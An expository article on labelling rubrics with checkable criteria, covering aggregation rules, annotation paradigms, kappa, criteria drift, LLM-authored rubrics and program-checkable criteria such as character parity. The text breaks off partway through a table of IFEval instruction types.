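# Labelling by rubric with checkable criteria: from character parity to key points in summaries

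## What a labelling rubric is and when a label is checkable

A labelling rubric is a written set of criteria for sorting items into categories, together with a rule that turns the verdicts on those criteria into a label. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and people who build datasets use them to sort texts, images or answers. In both cases the author writes the criteria down before the grading starts, so that several graders can sort the same items in the same way and someone else can check their work afterwards. Two small tasks will serve as examples throughout:

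- Label the text EVEN if its number of characters is even.
- Label the summary PASS if it states at least six of the source's eight key points.

A one-line program can do the parity task. The summary task needs a reader to decide whether each of eight key points is present, and some of those decisions are open to argument. For example, if the source reports that profits fell by a third, readers could disagree about whether a summary that mentions "weaker profits" states the point. Someone who asks for EVEN texts wants texts with an even number of characters, but someone who asks for PASS summaries probably wants good summaries and hopes that counting key points will find them.

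Rubrics matter in AI now because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write long answers to questions that have no answer key. Developers grade these answers criterion by criterion, often with another language model as the grader. They also use the scores in training. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes using them to select good training examples and to reward a model in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

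### The parts of a rubric

A *label* is the category or score that an item ends up with, such as EVEN, PASS or 4 out of 5. A *criterion* is one condition, which an item meets or does not meet. A *verdict* is the decision on one criterion for one item, and the *grader* is whoever or whatever makes it: a program, a person or a language model. An *aggregation rule* combines the verdicts into the label. Put together, a rubric is a function:

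$$\text{label}(x) = A\big(c_1(x), c_2(x), \ldots, c_n(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the item, each $c_i(x)$ is a verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) and $A$ is the aggregation rule. In the parity task, $n = 1$ and $A$ turns 1 into EVEN and 0 into ODD. In the summary task, $n = 8$ and $A$ returns PASS when $c_1(x) + \cdots + c_8(x) \geq 6$ and FAIL otherwise. A weighted sum is a common choice of $A$. *Not All Criteria Matter* uses weights that are zero or more and add up to one. Eight weights of 1/8 with a pass mark of 0.75 reproduce the summary task's rule.

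*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses similar notation but lets the criteria change with the prompt. The criteria for the summary task also have to change with the source, because eight key points about a bridge collapse can't be used to grade a summary of a budget. Only the rule that a summary must include at least six of the eight points stays fixed. Someone has to write the eight points for each source before anyone grades a summary of it, so a dispute about a label may be a dispute about those points.

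The list makes disagreements easy to locate. Two graders who give the same eight verdicts must reach the same label, because $A$ determines the label from the verdicts. If one grader reaches PASS and the other FAIL, they can go down the list and find the key point on which their verdicts differ.

The formula does not include the *intended label*, which is the label the rubric's author would give the item with full information and after reflection. The rubric is meant to reproduce that label, but it can fail to do so even when every grader follows it exactly.

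The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. Medieval monks began each major section of a copied book with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a section heading. Measurement specialists who scored students' compositions later borrowed the word for their scoring rules, although "scoring guide" would have been plainer. James Popham, an education professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives this history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), published by ASCD, an association of educators.

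Popham divides a rubric into three parts. The *evaluative criteria* separate acceptable from unacceptable work; for an essay they might be organisation, word choice and supporting detail. The *quality definitions* describe each level of quality for each criterion. The *scoring strategy* is either analytic, where the scorer gives a separate score for each criterion, or holistic, where the scorer considers all the criteria together and makes one overall judgement.

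The quality definitions are part of each $c_i$ in the function above, so they aren't visible in the notation, and it is easy to leave gaps in them. Popham's sample rubric for drawing graphs has such a gap. It gives three points to a completely accurate graph with an appropriate title and axis labels, two points to an almost completely accurate graph with almost all of these appropriate, and one point to an inaccurate graph with fewer than half of them appropriate. A completely accurate graph with exactly half of them appropriate fits none of the levels. Popham might not have minded much, since he advised anyone forced to choose between agreement among scorers and usefulness in teaching to choose teaching, but an author who wants labels that other people can check puts agreement first.

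Holistic scoring does not fit the function, because the scorer records no separate verdicts. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) regard holistic scoring as a forerunner of the rubric. They also add a finer category than Popham's analytic scoring, the *atomic* rubric, in which each criterion is a minimal proposition that the grader marks yes or no. The parity and summary tasks both use atomic rubrics.

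### Checkable labels and bare ratings

A label is checkable when a second grader with the same item and rubric can independently reach the same verdicts and point to the evidence for them. The evidence for EVEN is a character count, such as 212. The evidence that a summary states a key point is the sentence that states it. A verdict of "not met" is harder to check because the checker has to read the whole summary to confirm that the point is missing. This is manageable for a 150-word summary but much less so for a 50-page report.

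With a bare rating, one grader may give a summary 4 out of 5 for quality and another may give it a 3, and nobody can show that either is mistaken. Unlike the graders with eight verdicts, these two have no list to compare item by item. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) argue in *RubricRAG* that a single score rarely explains why an answer is good or bad or which requirements it missed, so a developer cannot tell from it what to fix.

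Describing scores in words does not always help. Popham mocked commercial rubrics whose top level was "a superior response to the task", which doesn't explain what makes a response superior. Chen and colleagues ask for criteria that are written in explicit language, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent and reproducible evaluation. Popham's example is in explicit language but is not open to independent and reproducible evaluation, which is the property that checking depends on.

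*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) builds the evidence requirement into software. The program sends each criterion to a language model in a separate call, and the model must return MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, with a sentence or two citing evidence from the item. CANNOT_ASSESS covers items that lack enough information to settle the criterion, which a forced yes or no would hide. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review. A checker should therefore go to the passage in the item, because the model's explanation of its decision is weaker evidence.

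### Defining criteria and proxy criteria

A *defining criterion* is the intended property itself, while a *proxy criterion* only tends to occur with that property. Parity is a defining criterion for EVEN because, once the author has settled what counts as a character, the label means only that the number of characters is even.

In the summary task, whether the criteria define the label or are a proxy for it depends on what the author wants PASS to mean. If PASS means meeting a client's contract that requires six of the eight key points, the criteria are defining, and a summary that states six meets the contract. More often the author wants summaries that would leave a reader correctly informed, and coverage, the share of the key points that a summary states, is a proxy for that. The rubric's wording is identical in both cases, so one has to know the intended label to tell a defining criterion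 from a proxy.

Proxies produce two kinds of error. A summary that states seven key points but gets wrong who sued whom is a *false pass* if the intended label is FAIL. A summary that states only the five points any reader would need, and states them well, is a *false fail* if the intended label is PASS. Both errors can occur even when all eight verdicts are right, so rechecking the verdicts will not reveal them.

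Teaching to the test may leave a student who was drilled on one multistep maths problem struggling with a different problem that requires the same skill. Popham reminded teachers that tests "are not the skills themselves". The same concern applies when a rubric supplies the reward for training a model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the combined rubric score as a "training-time proxy objective".

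### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

The rubric's author decides what the intended label is, but graders have their own views. This is constantly a problem with labels such as "hateful", where people disagree about the right answer even after discussion, but hardly ever with parity.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to annotate, or label, data. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In *descriptive* annotation, the guidelines encourage annotators to give their own views, and the dataset becomes a detailed survey of opinion. Prescriptive labels suit a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy, while descriptive labels suit a researcher studying how groups differ over what is offensive.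 Röttger and colleagues accept either approach but object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels then neither record a clear range of opinions nor apply one opinion consistently.

To illustrate the contrast, they had 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group saw the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group saw "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", an instruction to set their own feelings aside, and a link to detailed guidelines. A control group saw the prescriptive question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members. On average, pairs of annotators in the prescriptive group agreed on 93.7% of posts, compared with 73.9% in the descriptive group and 72.5%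 in the control group.

The annotators in the control group had a definition with two stated conditions, but they agreed no better than those whom the researchers had asked for their personal feelings. The higher agreement in the group with guidelines therefore seems to come from the detail in those guidelines. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so all three groups would probably have agreed more on an ordinary sample.

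When annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines do not cover the case, and whoever wrote them can find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators may disagree because they hold different beliefs or because someone was careless, and the labels alone do not show which. A second annotator who answers "no, I don't feel that" has not shown that the first was wrong. Checkable labels, in the sense used here, are therefore prescriptive ones.

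### Reliability, validity and kappa

*Reliability* is how much independent graders agree when they apply the same rubric. *Validity* is how closely the rubric's labels match the intended labels. The idea of validity comes from psychological testing, where nobody can inspect a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to tests of language models and describes construct validity as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In the hate speech experiment, the 93.7% is evidence that the guidelines are reliable, but not that they define hate speech correctly.

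The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two graders agree, and it misleads whenever one label is much commoner than the other. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is how often the two graders would give the same label if each assigned labels at their own usual rates without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

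Take 100 summaries, of which a careful reference grader has labelled 79 PASS and 21 FAIL. A lazy grader labels every summary PASS without opening it. The two agree on 79 summaries, so $p_o = 0.79$. The lazy grader's rates are 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL, so $p_e = 0.79 \times 1 + 0.21 \times 0 = 0.79$. The numerator is zero, and so is kappa. Now add a grader who reads the summaries and makes mistakes in both directions:

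| Grader | Matches on the 79 PASS | Matches on the 21 FAIL | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything PASS | 79 | 0 | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| Reads the summaries | 64 | 15 | 79% | 61.6% | 0.45 |

The percentages are the same, but only one of these graders is useful for finding bad summaries. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) use "reliability" more narrowly than "agreement", to mean how well an assessment distinguishes between patients. The lazy grader often agrees but is unreliable in this sense, because the grader's labels don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

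Kappa has several versions, which differ in how they define chance agreement. The one above is Cohen's. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe one that assumes both graders toss a fair coin and one that assumes both use the average of their two rates. These give 0.58 and −0.12 for the lazy grader, so a reader needs to know which version an author has used. Kappa is also less precise in small samples. In the guide's main example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 of them. Cohen's kappa is 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.

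In the hate speech experiment, the descriptive group's 73.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.20, the control group's 72.5% to 0.15, and the prescriptive group's 93.7% to 0.78. These are Fleiss' kappas, which extend the shared-rate version to many graders. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade research reports against yes-or-no criteria, the models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, almost exactly the lazy grader's figure, but their kappa was 0.53.

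*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a grader when the right labels are already known, because what matters then is accuracy, not chance agreement. Kappa can also be low when one label is rare, even for a grader who handles the rare label well. Suppose 10 items in 1,000 deserve FAIL, and a grader catches 9 of them while wrongly failing 50 of the other 990. That grader might be an excellent first filter, but its kappa is about 0.25. The objection to kappa is sound when trustworthy reference labels exist, but comparing two graders of equal standing, neither of whom counts as the truth, still requires some correction for chance.

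No measure of agreement can show that labels are valid, and a highly reliable judge can still have a plain defect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, agreed with itself across runs more than any other judge whose consistency they measured, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also strongly favoured one position. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, one position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the model's kappa against those answers was 0.29.

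## Turning an intended label into criteria

People can often sort items before they can explain how. An editor can tell a good summary from a bad one, but telling a grader to look for "good" summaries is no use. Drafting a rubric means finding the editor's reasons and writing each one as a condition that someone else can check. The procedure below is based more on the experience of several teams than on experiments.

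1. Collect items whose intended label is clear, with some for each label. Leave the hard cases for later, because they force the author to decide what the label means while still working out how to describe it.
2. Write down why each item has its label. A note on a bad summary might read: "FAIL, because it doesn't say why profits fell and it puts the factory fire in the wrong year."
3. Split the reasons into single conditions. That note contains two: the summary gives the cause of the fall in profits, and it gives the right year for the fire.
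4. Fix the scope of each condition. "Names the company" could apply to the first sentence or to the whole summary, and the same summary could meet one version and not the other.
5. Write rulings on borderline cases next to the criterion they concern, so that the next grader decides them the same way.
6. Mark each criterion as required or optional.
7. Try the draft on fresh items. Where the rubric gives the wrong label, look for a missing or badly worded criterion and go back to the step that produced it.

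An author who already has written guidelines can start by splitting them into criteria, as the RE-AD system does. An author with many labelled items can revise more systematically in the last step, and RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults, covers some of the problems to look for.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives its criteria from the comments that experts write on documents. Its instructions forbid any criterion without at least one example in those comments. This excludes criteria that sound sensible but that no expert has applied, though it also excludes criteria for faults that nobody has made yet.

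Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, followed something close to the later steps when they built a test for AI agents that search the web and write reports. Their experts recorded whether the user's request stated each requirement or only implied it, and separately whether the requirement was a must-have. An implied requirement can still be a must-have. For example, someone who asks for a summary rarely says that it mustn't invent facts, but would reject one that did. The experts also wrote units, dates and tolerances into the criteria, and then went through rounds of inspection and revision. If reports scored very low on a task, the team checked the task for flaws. The 203 tasks had 4,014 criteria and took more than 4,500 hours to annotate, or over an hour per criterion.

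### Tests for a single criterion

A criterion should contain one condition. A guide that appears in both *Chasing the Tail* (2025) and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. If the response does only the first, neither "met" nor "not met" is a fair verdict, so the guide splits the criterion in two. The word "and" can mean that a criterion needs splitting, but not always. "States that the company closed its plants in Leeds and Hull" contains two facts if the rubric's author would give any credit to a summary that mentions only Leeds, and one if not.

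Criteria should not overlap, because overlap counts the same information twice. Suppose two of the eight key points in the summary task amount to "profits fell". A summary that omits the fall in profits and one other point then misses three of the eight and fails, although it left out only two facts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with guidelines for rubric authors, forbids two criteria from grading the same piece of information. It also requires the criteria to be complete enough that a reader could reconstruct the ideal answer from them. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, has similar requirements. Many kinds of writing have no ideal answer, so rubrics for them cannot meet the completeness requirement.

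The grader should be able to reach a verdict from the criterion and the item alone. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" depends on the grader knowing the capital, so the guide in *Chasing the Tail* adds that it is Ottawa. Including such facts matters a good deal when the grader sees little else. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, gives its LLM judge one response and one criterion at a time, without the prompt that produced the response.

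The grader should also be able to point to something in the text that supports its judgement, which is hard when the judgement rests on something being missing. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* avoids this by describing the fault as it appears in the text. It rejects "The artifact should include concrete evidence" and prefers a criterion that applies when the text makes a claim without the evidence needed to support it. The grader can then point to the unsupported claim. In this kind of rubric, meeting a criterion counts against the item.

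If a client's contract requires summaries in English, that criterion belongs in the labelling rubric even if every summary so far has been in English. The guide in *Chasing the Tail* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model should fail about half of the criteria. That advice suits ranking responses better than labelling them, because a criterion that every response meets doesn't help to rank them.

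### Rewriting "the summary is complete"

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as an example of a bad criterion, because it doesn't specify what would count as clear or sufficiently detailed. "The summary is complete" has the same fault. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge whether answers to questions about an article were complete. Five workers from a selected group of eight judged each answer, with the article in front of them. Their Fleiss' kappa on the choice between complete and incomplete was only 0.328. Their written explanations showed that workers who chose different labels had sometimes noticed the same omission but disagreed about how much it mattered.

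The rewriting below removes the open questions step by step, using the company whose profits fell.

| Wording | What a grader still has to guess |
|---|---|
| The summary is complete. | Complete compared with what? |
| The summary states everything important in the source. | Which points are important? |
| The summary states at least six of eight listed key points, one of which is "profits fell by a third because of the factory fire". | Does a summary that gives the fall but not the cause state this point? |
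| The list has "profits fell by a third" and "the fire caused the fall in profits" as separate points. | Does "weaker profits" count? Does the headline count? |
| The body of the summary states that profits fell by a third. "Down 33%" counts and "weaker profits" does not. The headline does not count. | Very little |

The last row covers only one key point, and the author has to do the same for the others. Splitting a point also makes the list longer. If eight points become nine, requiring six is a weaker demand, so the author must reconsider the threshold or drop another point.

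The finished criteria are narrower than the label they replace. A summary could meet every criterion by stating all the points as disconnected sentences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against rubrics that only check whether A or B is mentioned, and recommends criteria on whether the parts connect and the causal links hold. The objection is fair, but some relations between facts can be checked too. A grader can check "the fire caused the fall in profits" by finding the sentence that states it, but has to use judgement for "the argument flows well" because no single sentence would show it.

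### Criteria drift

Testing a draft on fresh items often changes the criteria themselves as well as their wording. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading.

They recruited nine people who had built products on language models and gave each up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. While the tool worked, the participants marked outputs good or bad and thought aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to find up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities.

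Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. The rule about hashtags was also ambiguous. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while another accepted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same program, which checked for the hash character and matched only the second participant's grades.

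Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before people have judged outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one small task. The hashtag rule left a question open, so any ruling on it would have improved the rubric, whereas the proper-noun rule was already clear and the participants relaxed it. If their intended label required proper nouns throughout, the relaxed rule would produce false passes. A rubric author who wants to change a criterion after seeing outputs should ask whether they would have chosen the new wording before they knew how well the model did.

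Later studies mostly confirm the effect. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had ten experts and ten lay people write criteria from a prompt, then revise them after reading three outputs. The criteria drifted and also converged, because everyone was now responding to features of the same outputs. Some change was to be expected, though, since the researchers had asked participants to refine or add criteria at that stage. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, reports a milder case, in which the experts tried the chatbot after writing their criteria and the criteria needed no major structural changes.

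Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability coefficient of 0.59 out of 1. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which is within the range of chance, so the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards moved. The weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable, which is fairly encouraging for rubric authors because a list of criteria may remain useful even when individual ratings change.

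*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to EvalGen. Its experts wrote criteria from the instruction alone, so that no criterion would favour a particular response. The team then checked rubrics against held-out responses. An author can get most of the benefit of both approaches by drafting criteria from the task, revising them on one batch of outputs, and freezing the wording before labelling a different batch. If a criterion has to change after that, someone must regrade the earlier items.

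### Experts, lay people and language models as authors

Szymanski and colleagues also compared the criteria written by experts, lay users and language models. For a prompt about breakfast cereal, a dietitian required cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model's criterion was a "detailed assessment and potential impact of added sugars". The dietitian's criterion is the easiest to check, although it needs splitting into three. The lay users generally cared more about layout and plain language, and the models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the prompt. After reading the outputs, the experts and lay users, unlike the models, wrote new criteria in response to errors and gaps. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old,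 and the researchers gave them only minimal instructions.

The lay users had all received help from a dietitian or a tutor, so they weren't quite an anonymous crowd. In the study of completeness, crowdworkers instead supplied the reasons, and Wadhwa and colleagues wrote a scoring rubric after reading them. This is probably a better use of a crowd than asking it for finished criteria, because the drafting procedure starts with reasons.

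RubricBench gives the clearest measure of how much the author matters. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with an instruction, a human preference between the two responses and an expert rubric, usually of four to six yes-or-no criteria. An LLM judge has to pick the response that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues ran each judge with no rubric, with a rubric that it had generated itself, and with the expert rubric:

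| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, and some judges did worse because the benchmark deliberately includes pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. These are hard cases, so the gap of 22 to 28 percentage points might be smaller in everyday grading. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen expert criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

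The rubrics generated by five different methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the expert criteria. The best of the five methods started from broad criteria that people had written. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the expert rubric. The benchmark's name for this figure, "hallucination rate", is too harsh, because a criterion that the experts left out can still be reasonable.

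Criteria can be checkable and still describe the wrong label. In one example, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries to queries for MongoDB, another database system, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No realistic program could do this. The expert rubric requires the response to say so, define a subset of queries that it supports, and write code for that subset. The generated rubric requires a particular software library and includes "all the cases" as a requirement. One response is a partial converter that claims to handle everything, and the other explains the problem and covers a stated subset. The generated rubric favours the first response despite its false claim, reversing the expert rubric's verdict.

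In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how often a generated rubric helps a judge. They trained two small models as judges and recorded the probability that each gave to the correct response, with and without a rubric from the same base model. Most rubrics barely changed this probability. Helpful rubrics were rare for both models, and for one of them, Tulu 3, harmful rubrics substantially outnumbered helpful ones.

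They then had GPT-5 score the rubrics for quality and picked 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad rubric. With the good rubrics, accuracy rose from 50.3% without a rubric to 58.5% for Tulu 3, and from 61.0% to 74.7% for Qwen3. With the bad ones, it fell to 39.6% and 49.3%. GPT-5 scored the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right response from the wrong one, so the selection accounts for some of this difference. Even so, both judges did worse with the bad rubrics than with none. Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training the judge to ignore rubrics that it classifies as misleading. For Tulu 3, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3%, whereas simply adding its own rubrics had lowered it to 52.8%.

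Rubricon tackles omissions more directly. A language model breaks the prompt into single requirements and marks each one as covered, partially covered or uncovered by the draft rubric. The system then turns those not fully covered into new criteria. Anyone drafting a rubric by hand could do the same check. Tkachenko and colleagues report that the full system's rubrics ranked responses with 9% greater alignment to expert rubrics' rankings than the best automatic alternative they tried.

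A coverage check can only find what the prompt contains, though. For the database request, it would list "handles all the cases" as a requirement and add it if it were missing. Rubricon also has a language model write deliberately weak responses and turns any overlooked defects into criteria, which might catch the converter that claims too much. Checks without human labels have a further limit. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified a rubric without using such labels and found that the LLM judges agreed more with one another, but not more with people.

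## Criteria a program can check, from character parity to word counts

Some criteria depend only on a text's length, its layout or the words it contains. A short program can check these and will give the same verdict every time. The rubric's author still has to make several decisions before a criterion is precise enough for a program to check, and the parity task requires more of them than one might expect.

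### What counts as a character

The parity rule can give different results for the word "café", depending on how a computer stores it. Computers store text as *code points*, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to letters, accents and other symbols. The é can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a code point for the accent. Both versions look like the same four characters on screen, but the first has four code points and the second has five.

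Files store code points as bytes, usually in an encoding called UTF-8. A plain letter takes one byte, while é and the separate accent each take two, so counting bytes gives five or six. Many programs also end a file with an invisible newline character, which adds one to any of these counts.

| Unit | How the file stores é | Count | Label | Label with a final newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | One code point | 4 | EVEN | ODD |
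| Code points | Letter plus accent | 5 | ODD | EVEN |
| UTF-8 bytes | One code point | 5 | ODD | EVEN |
| UTF-8 bytes | Letter plus accent | 6 | EVEN | ODD |

Nobody has miscounted in any of these rows. The rule simply doesn't determine a label until the author has named the unit, the treatment of whitespace and the *normalisation*, which means converting equivalent ways of storing a text into one. Unicode defines several normal forms, and the one called NFC joins the e and its accent into a single é. In Python, the complete rule might be:

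```
import unicodedata

def label(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)
    text = text.replace("\r\n", "\n")
    text = text.strip()
    return "EVEN" if len(text) % 2 == 0 else "ODD"
```

The second step is needed because Windows programs often mark the end of a line with two code points where other systems use one. Without it, the same poem could have different lengths on two computers, although its label would change only if it had an odd number of line breaks. The third step removes whitespace from both ends but keeps the spaces between words, which count towards the length. Python's `len` counts code points, whereas JavaScript's `length` counts 16-bit units, so a thumbs-up emoji counts as 1 in Python and 2 in JavaScript. Translating the program into JavaScript could therefore change some labels without anyone noticing.

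Text copied from a web page may contain an invisible zero-width space, which `strip` does not remove. An empty text is EVEN, because zero is even. An author may not want these results, but anyone who disputes a label can point to the line of code responsible.

A program that counts words also needs a definition of a word. "A well-known café" has three words if the program splits the text at spaces and four if it also splits at hyphens. The definition should also cover numbers, web addresses and dashes without spaces around them.

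### Why parity suits a program and not a reader

In computer science, *parity* usually means whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is even. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the efficient method, which is to go through the string once and keep a single bit that holds the parity so far. To check whether a text has an even number of characters, a program flips the bit at every character. It doesn't miscount, and it needs only that one bit to store the parity, however long the text is.

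People do lose their place, and parity is unusually unforgiving of that. Suppose a reader miscounts each of $n$ characters by one, independently, with probability $p$. An odd number of mistakes gives the wrong parity, and an even number gives the right one. To find the chance of an even number, score each character $+1$ if the reader counts it correctly and $-1$ if not. The average score for one character is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. The product of all $n$ scores is $+1$ when the number of mistakes is even and $-1$ when it is odd, and because the mistakes are independent, its average is $(1-2p)^n$. This is the probability of an even number of mistakes minus the probability of an odd number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

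$$P(\text{parity right}) = \frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the reader is right about 83% of the time for 20 characters and about 51% of the time for 200, barely better than chance. If three readers labelled the 200-character text independently and the majority decided, the chance of a correct label would rise only from 50.9% to 51.3%. Real mistakes are less regular, since a tired reader may skip a whole line, but skipping a line of unknown length also makes the parity a guess.

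Counting errors matter less for the criterion "at least 100 words" than for parity. A reader who miscounts one word in a hundred will make about one mistake in a text of 120 words, and would have to miss 21 words to give the wrong verdict. The same reader would get the parity of the word count right only 54% of the time. If the text has exactly 100 words and the reader is as likely to overcount as to undercount, the verdict on the threshold is wrong about 27% of the time. But few texts are that close to a threshold, while a miscount of one character is enough to get the parity of any text wrong.

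### Language models as counters

Research from 2026 suggests that an LLM judge given the parity criterion along with the rest of a rubric will often get it wrong if it answers without running code.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers, the networks behind language models, can compute or learn. One theory uses *average sensitivity*, the average number of symbols in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, that number is $n$, the length of the string. Majority is a threshold criterion, met when more than half the symbols are 1s. Its average sensitivity grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, because a single symbol matters only when the string is nearly tied. The theory predicts that training will have difficulty finding a solution when sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

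Small transformers behaved as this theory predicts on both tasks. They learned majority, and some trained on strings of up to 32 symbols could handle strings of 256. On parity they failed to fit even their training data. Some of the other theories show that a transformer can compute parity in principle, so Altabaa and colleagues suspect an obstacle in training. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers scored at least 96.8% on majority tasks with strings longer than those in training, but their performance on parity did not carry over to longer strings.

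Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five large pretrained models, with three solved examples in each prompt and reasoning switched off. None solved parity for strings of 128 symbols, with solving defined as about 95% accuracy. None solved majority either, so sensitivity can't fully explain why large models fail, and we can't assume that an LLM judge will reliably check whether a count passes a threshold.

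Characters are also hard to count in ordinary words, because language models process text in *tokens*, chunks that often contain several letters, and so do not receive the characters one by one. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included counting the characters in single words. Without examples or a thinking mode, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and on 46.2% of words that formed six or more. Gemma4-31B counted 11 characters in "undeclared", which has 10, and 14 in "verisimilarly", which has 13. An error of one is harmless under most thresholds, and Larni and colleagues report a relaxed score that accepts it, but it always reverses the parity label.

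Larger models did better. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on English words and random strings rose from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 95.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The study included no closed models and nothing above 32 billion parameters, so the best current systems may well handle single words reliably. Whole documents are much harder, and when asked to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

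Models that reason before they answer can get around the problem by writing out the characters one at a time and keeping a running tally, which applies the one-bit method step by step. Altabaa and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer can simulate any computation with enough intermediate steps, but results in practice are mixed. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count a target item among distractors, and accuracy was between 10% and 48% when they answered immediately. Reasoning raised the counting capacity of two models by 64% and 113%, left two others unchanged, and lowered that of another by 40%, because it kept recounting in groups until it ran out of its token budget. It makes more sense to have the model write a counting program, or to use an existing one.

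### IFEval and its two ways of scoring

Tests of language models built on such programs go back to Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, avoids instructions like "write with a funny tone", on which graders may reasonably disagree, and uses only instructions that a simple program can check. There are 25 types in nine groups:

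| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in one named language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least, around or at most a set number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
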